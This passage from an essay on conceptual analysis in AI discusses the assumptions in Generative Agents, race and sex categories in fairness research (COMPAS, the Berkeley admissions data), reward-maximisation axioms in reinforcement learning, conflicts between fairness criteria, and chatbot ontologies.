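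Some of these assumptions can change what an agent does. The designers describe breakfast in one's room as an event of low importance and a break-up as one of high importance. Suppose an agent is deciding what to tell a friend about her week, and the program scores each memory from 0 to 1 for recency, importance and relevance, then adds the scores. This morning's breakfast gets 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, or 1.5 in total. Monday's break-up gets 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, or 1.9, so she talks about the break-up. If breakfast was her family's first meal after a religious fast, an importance of 0.8 would raise its total to 2.2, and she would talk about breakfast instead. But the language model can give it that score only if the agent's persona or the record of the meal mentions the fast.

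Other criticisms are weaker. One is that a user can set fire to an agent's stove without affecting her persona, but the designers could fix this without changing their view of what a person is. Summarising records a few times a day implies a theory of reflection only if someone calls it "reflection" and draws conclusions about people from it. Haghighi and colleagues also go too far in saying that the architecture makes other conceptions of humanness unthinkable, since a language model can discuss humans as interconnected beings if someone asks. The design does make such ideas harder to act on, because the agents have no collective memory. This hardly matters in a video game, but it could matter a good deal to a sociologist using the agents to predict how a village would respond to a flood.

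The designers evaluated the agents with a version of the Turing test. They compared the full system with versions that lacked some of the memory, reflection or planning, and with crowd workers who played the same characters. The full system's behaviour was rated more believable than the crowd workers'. Haghighi and colleagues suggest that the test counted memory lapses as errors, although such lapses are typical of people. The crowd workers may also have done badly because they were acting out someone else's life. In either case, the comparison with crowd workers shows that "believable" did not mean "like a human being".

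The paper proposes four "orientations" for designers, each with a question to ask of a system. For pluralism, the question is whether the system leaves room for more than one way of understanding reality, which here draws attention to the importance scores. For groundedness, it is whether the system presents those ways through particular situations or as abstract labels, and the one-paragraph personas do the latter. For liveliness, it is whether categories can change over time, which the personas cannot. For enactment, it is whether the finished system does what its designers intended, which is the problem with the believability test.

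Following this advice can make a system less capable. One of the paper's examples of groundedness is a chatbot that the artist Stephanie Dinkins trained on oral histories from her family. She says talking to it can be like talking to a two-year-old.

### Race and sex as columns of data

Datasets often store a person's race as a single table entry. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) objects that this treats race as a fixed attribute of individuals, when institutions and history have shaped it. The word "race" also covers several variables. The race a woman reports on a form may differ from the race a stranger would assign her, the race she thinks strangers assign her, and the race her skin colour might suggest. Self-reported race suits a study of disease rates, while a study of racial profiling can use the race a stranger would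 assign.

The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, ProPublica journalists reported that it gave Black and white defendants high scores at different rates, and the company behind it reanalysed the same data, which came from a sheriff's office in Florida, to defend it. One of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had decided each defendant's race. If officers judged by appearance, the figures describe the people whom officials saw as Black, a somewhat different group from the one they would describe if defendants had reported their own race.

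Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, question the causal models that some researchers use to identify discrimination. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, but within departments women did about as well as men. A simplified version with 100 men and 100 women shows how this can happen:

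| Department | Acceptance rate for both sexes | Men who apply | Women who apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| History | 25% | 20 | 60 |
| Total accepted | | 45 | 35 |

A causal model treats department choice as a function of sex, D = f(S), and admission as a function of both, A = g(S, D). The direct effect of sex on admission to maths is the difference that remains when we set everyone's department to maths and change only S:

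P(A | do(S = male), do(D = maths)) − P(A | do(S = female), do(D = maths))

In the simplified version this is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the model finds no direct discrimination.

The calculation depends on modularity, the assumption that we can alter one causal link and leave the others as they were. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption fails for sex as a social category, which they compare to being Catholic. Going to Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what being Catholic is, not effects of a separate property of Catholicness. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would mean something else. Similarly, they argue, the association of maths with men is part of what sex means in our society. Modelling this association as a detachable effect of sex therefore assumes a particular view of what sex is.

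A defender of causal models can reply that admissions officers react to what is on the form, and that an experimenter can change only the entry for sex. This is a good reply if we want to know whether officers treat otherwise identical applications differently, and the estimated effect of zero is correct for that question. Neither the reply nor the estimate settles whether a university may fairly rely on choices of department that already reflect ideas about men and women.

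### The basic concepts of a field

Analysts can also examine concepts that a whole field shares. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and learns to increase their total. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), whose title alludes to Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism", identifies three assumptions behind this research. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. They treat learning as finding a solution, after which the agent can stop. They also assume that any goal can be expressed as maximising reward.

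The assumption about reward has an exact analysis. Earlier work described by Abel and colleagues shows that, on a natural reading of "goal", a reward function can capture a set of preferences only if they satisfy five axioms. One axiom, completeness, requires that any two outcomes be ranked, with ties allowed. Someone who cannot compare a walk on the beach with a breakfast violates it.

Another axiom, independence, rules out a common attitude to risk. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If u is the value of a prize in millions, and nothing has a value of 0, the two choices require

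0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) and 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1)

No values satisfy both, so an agent that maximises expected reward cannot have these preferences, however long it trains. Abel and colleagues want researchers to know what they exclude by using rewards, not to stop using them. Researchers can establish this commitment from the design alone, and a benchmark that scored agents by their total reward would never reveal it.

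*Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning* (Grote and Huang, 2026) discusses how to repair concepts as well as criticise them. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. It starts from the purpose a concept should serve and revises the concept's meaning to serve that purpose better. In machine learning, researchers must also be able to turn the revised concept into something they can measure.

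Fairness is one of their cases. Suppose a bank's program flags applicants who will default on a loan. In two groups of 100 people, it catches 80 per cent of the defaulters, and 80 per cent of the people it flags do default:

| Group | Defaulters | Defaulters flagged | Repayers flagged | Share of repayers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 of 50, or 20% |
| B | 20 | 16 | 4 | 4 of 80, or 5% |

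The program satisfies predictive parity, because a flag is equally reliable in both groups. It fails equalised odds, which requires equal error rates, because it wrongly flags a larger share of group A's repayers. When default rates differ between groups, no classifier that correctly flags some people and wrongly flags others can meet both criteria. Some writers concluded that the concept of algorithmic fairness is inconsistent. The philosopher Fabian Beigang instead clarified the motivation for each criterion, revised both criteria, and proved that a model can satisfy both revised versions at once.

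### Categories in generated text

When Köhler and Neuhaus analysed text from ChatGPT 3.5, they avoided philosophical terms in their prompts, because a prompt about "tropes" produces text that is committed to tropes. They also varied the wording of their questions and kept only the categories that the model used consistently. In the resulting hierarchy, concrete entities divide into objects and occurrences, and a bird flying past a window is an occurrence.

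The definition of commitment relies on logical entailment, so other people can check the reported contradictions. For example, ChatGPT defined abstract entities as those that lack a tangible, material existence. This contradicts its claim, made at least sometimes, that shadows lack such an existence but are not abstract.

Köhler and Neuhaus think the hierarchy may approximate the common-sense ontology of the people who wrote the training texts. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir (2024) similarly suggest in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* that language models can expose bias in the typical examples people associate with a concept. Inferring the writers' ontology avoids the difficulty of attributing one to the model. But developers also train chatbots to answer in a certain manner, so some of the hierarchy's categories may come from that later training.

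### Whether the criticism changes anything

Conceptual analysis has no agreed procedure comparable to testing on held-out data. In Haghighi and colleagues' study, at least two researchers analysed each exercise separately and then refined their interpretations in discussion. Another team could still study the same agents and identify different assumptions. Some parts of the analysis are stricter, since anyone can check whether a goal violates completeness or a text contradicts itself. For the rest, analysts can predict how the system's behaviour would change if an assumption changed, as in the example of the breakfast after a fast, and someone can then test the prediction.

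Analysts who agree that a standard concept needs examination also disagree over what should replace it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes up the criticisms by Abel and colleagues, who want researchers to think of learning as adaptation. It criticizes them for making no use of the long history of evolutionary algorithms, which could give that idea some substance. Hanna and colleagues discuss a proposal by Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes to replace racial categories with "race-like" ones that an algorithm would derive from patterns of segregation. They accept most of Benthall and Haynes's account of the problem but reject their solution, because people would still read the new categories as race and because race, though socially constructed, has real effects that researchers need to measure.

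Models' statements about themselves are weak evidence of their ontological commitments. Bard's responses to Haghighi and colleagues described its ontological underpinnings as "fluid and adaptable" and its internal model as adjusting to new data, but talking to a chatbot does not ordinarily change its weights. Copilot's response was that it did not exist in any ontology. The analysis of Generative Agents avoids this problem because it relies on published code and documentation.

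A correct analysis may also not change any design decision. Agre warned that AI researchers' innovations, even those meant to be radical, would turn out to contain traditional assumptions. Neufeld (2024), in *Engineering Social Concepts*, points out that, on the leading psychological theories, stereotypes respond to statistical patterns in people's surroundings, so revising a social concept will not remove them unless those patterns change too. *What's wrong with conceptual amelioration* (2026) argues that people who try to improve social concepts overstate how much this contributes to social change.

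Conceptual analysis has changed datasets and metrics, which are easier to change than how a society thinks. *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial face-analysis software by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, grouped faces by skin tone because labels for race and ethnicity are unstable. Hanna and colleagues credit Buolamwini and her collaborators with a marked shift among fairness researchers toward defining groups by physical characteristics when testing computer vision systems. This approach suits software that receives only a person's appearance. Hanna and colleagues add that researchers should not equate skin tone with race, and that the audits did not rethink gender in the same way.

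Grote and Huang describe a case in which conceptual analysis produced a new benchmark. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that tests of narrow skills are a poor measure of intelligence in artificial systems. He redefined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and built a set of puzzles, known as ARC, to measure it. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an unfamiliar rule, which the system must work out and apply. Researchers who reject Chollet's definition can still use the scores to compare how well systems pick up new rules.
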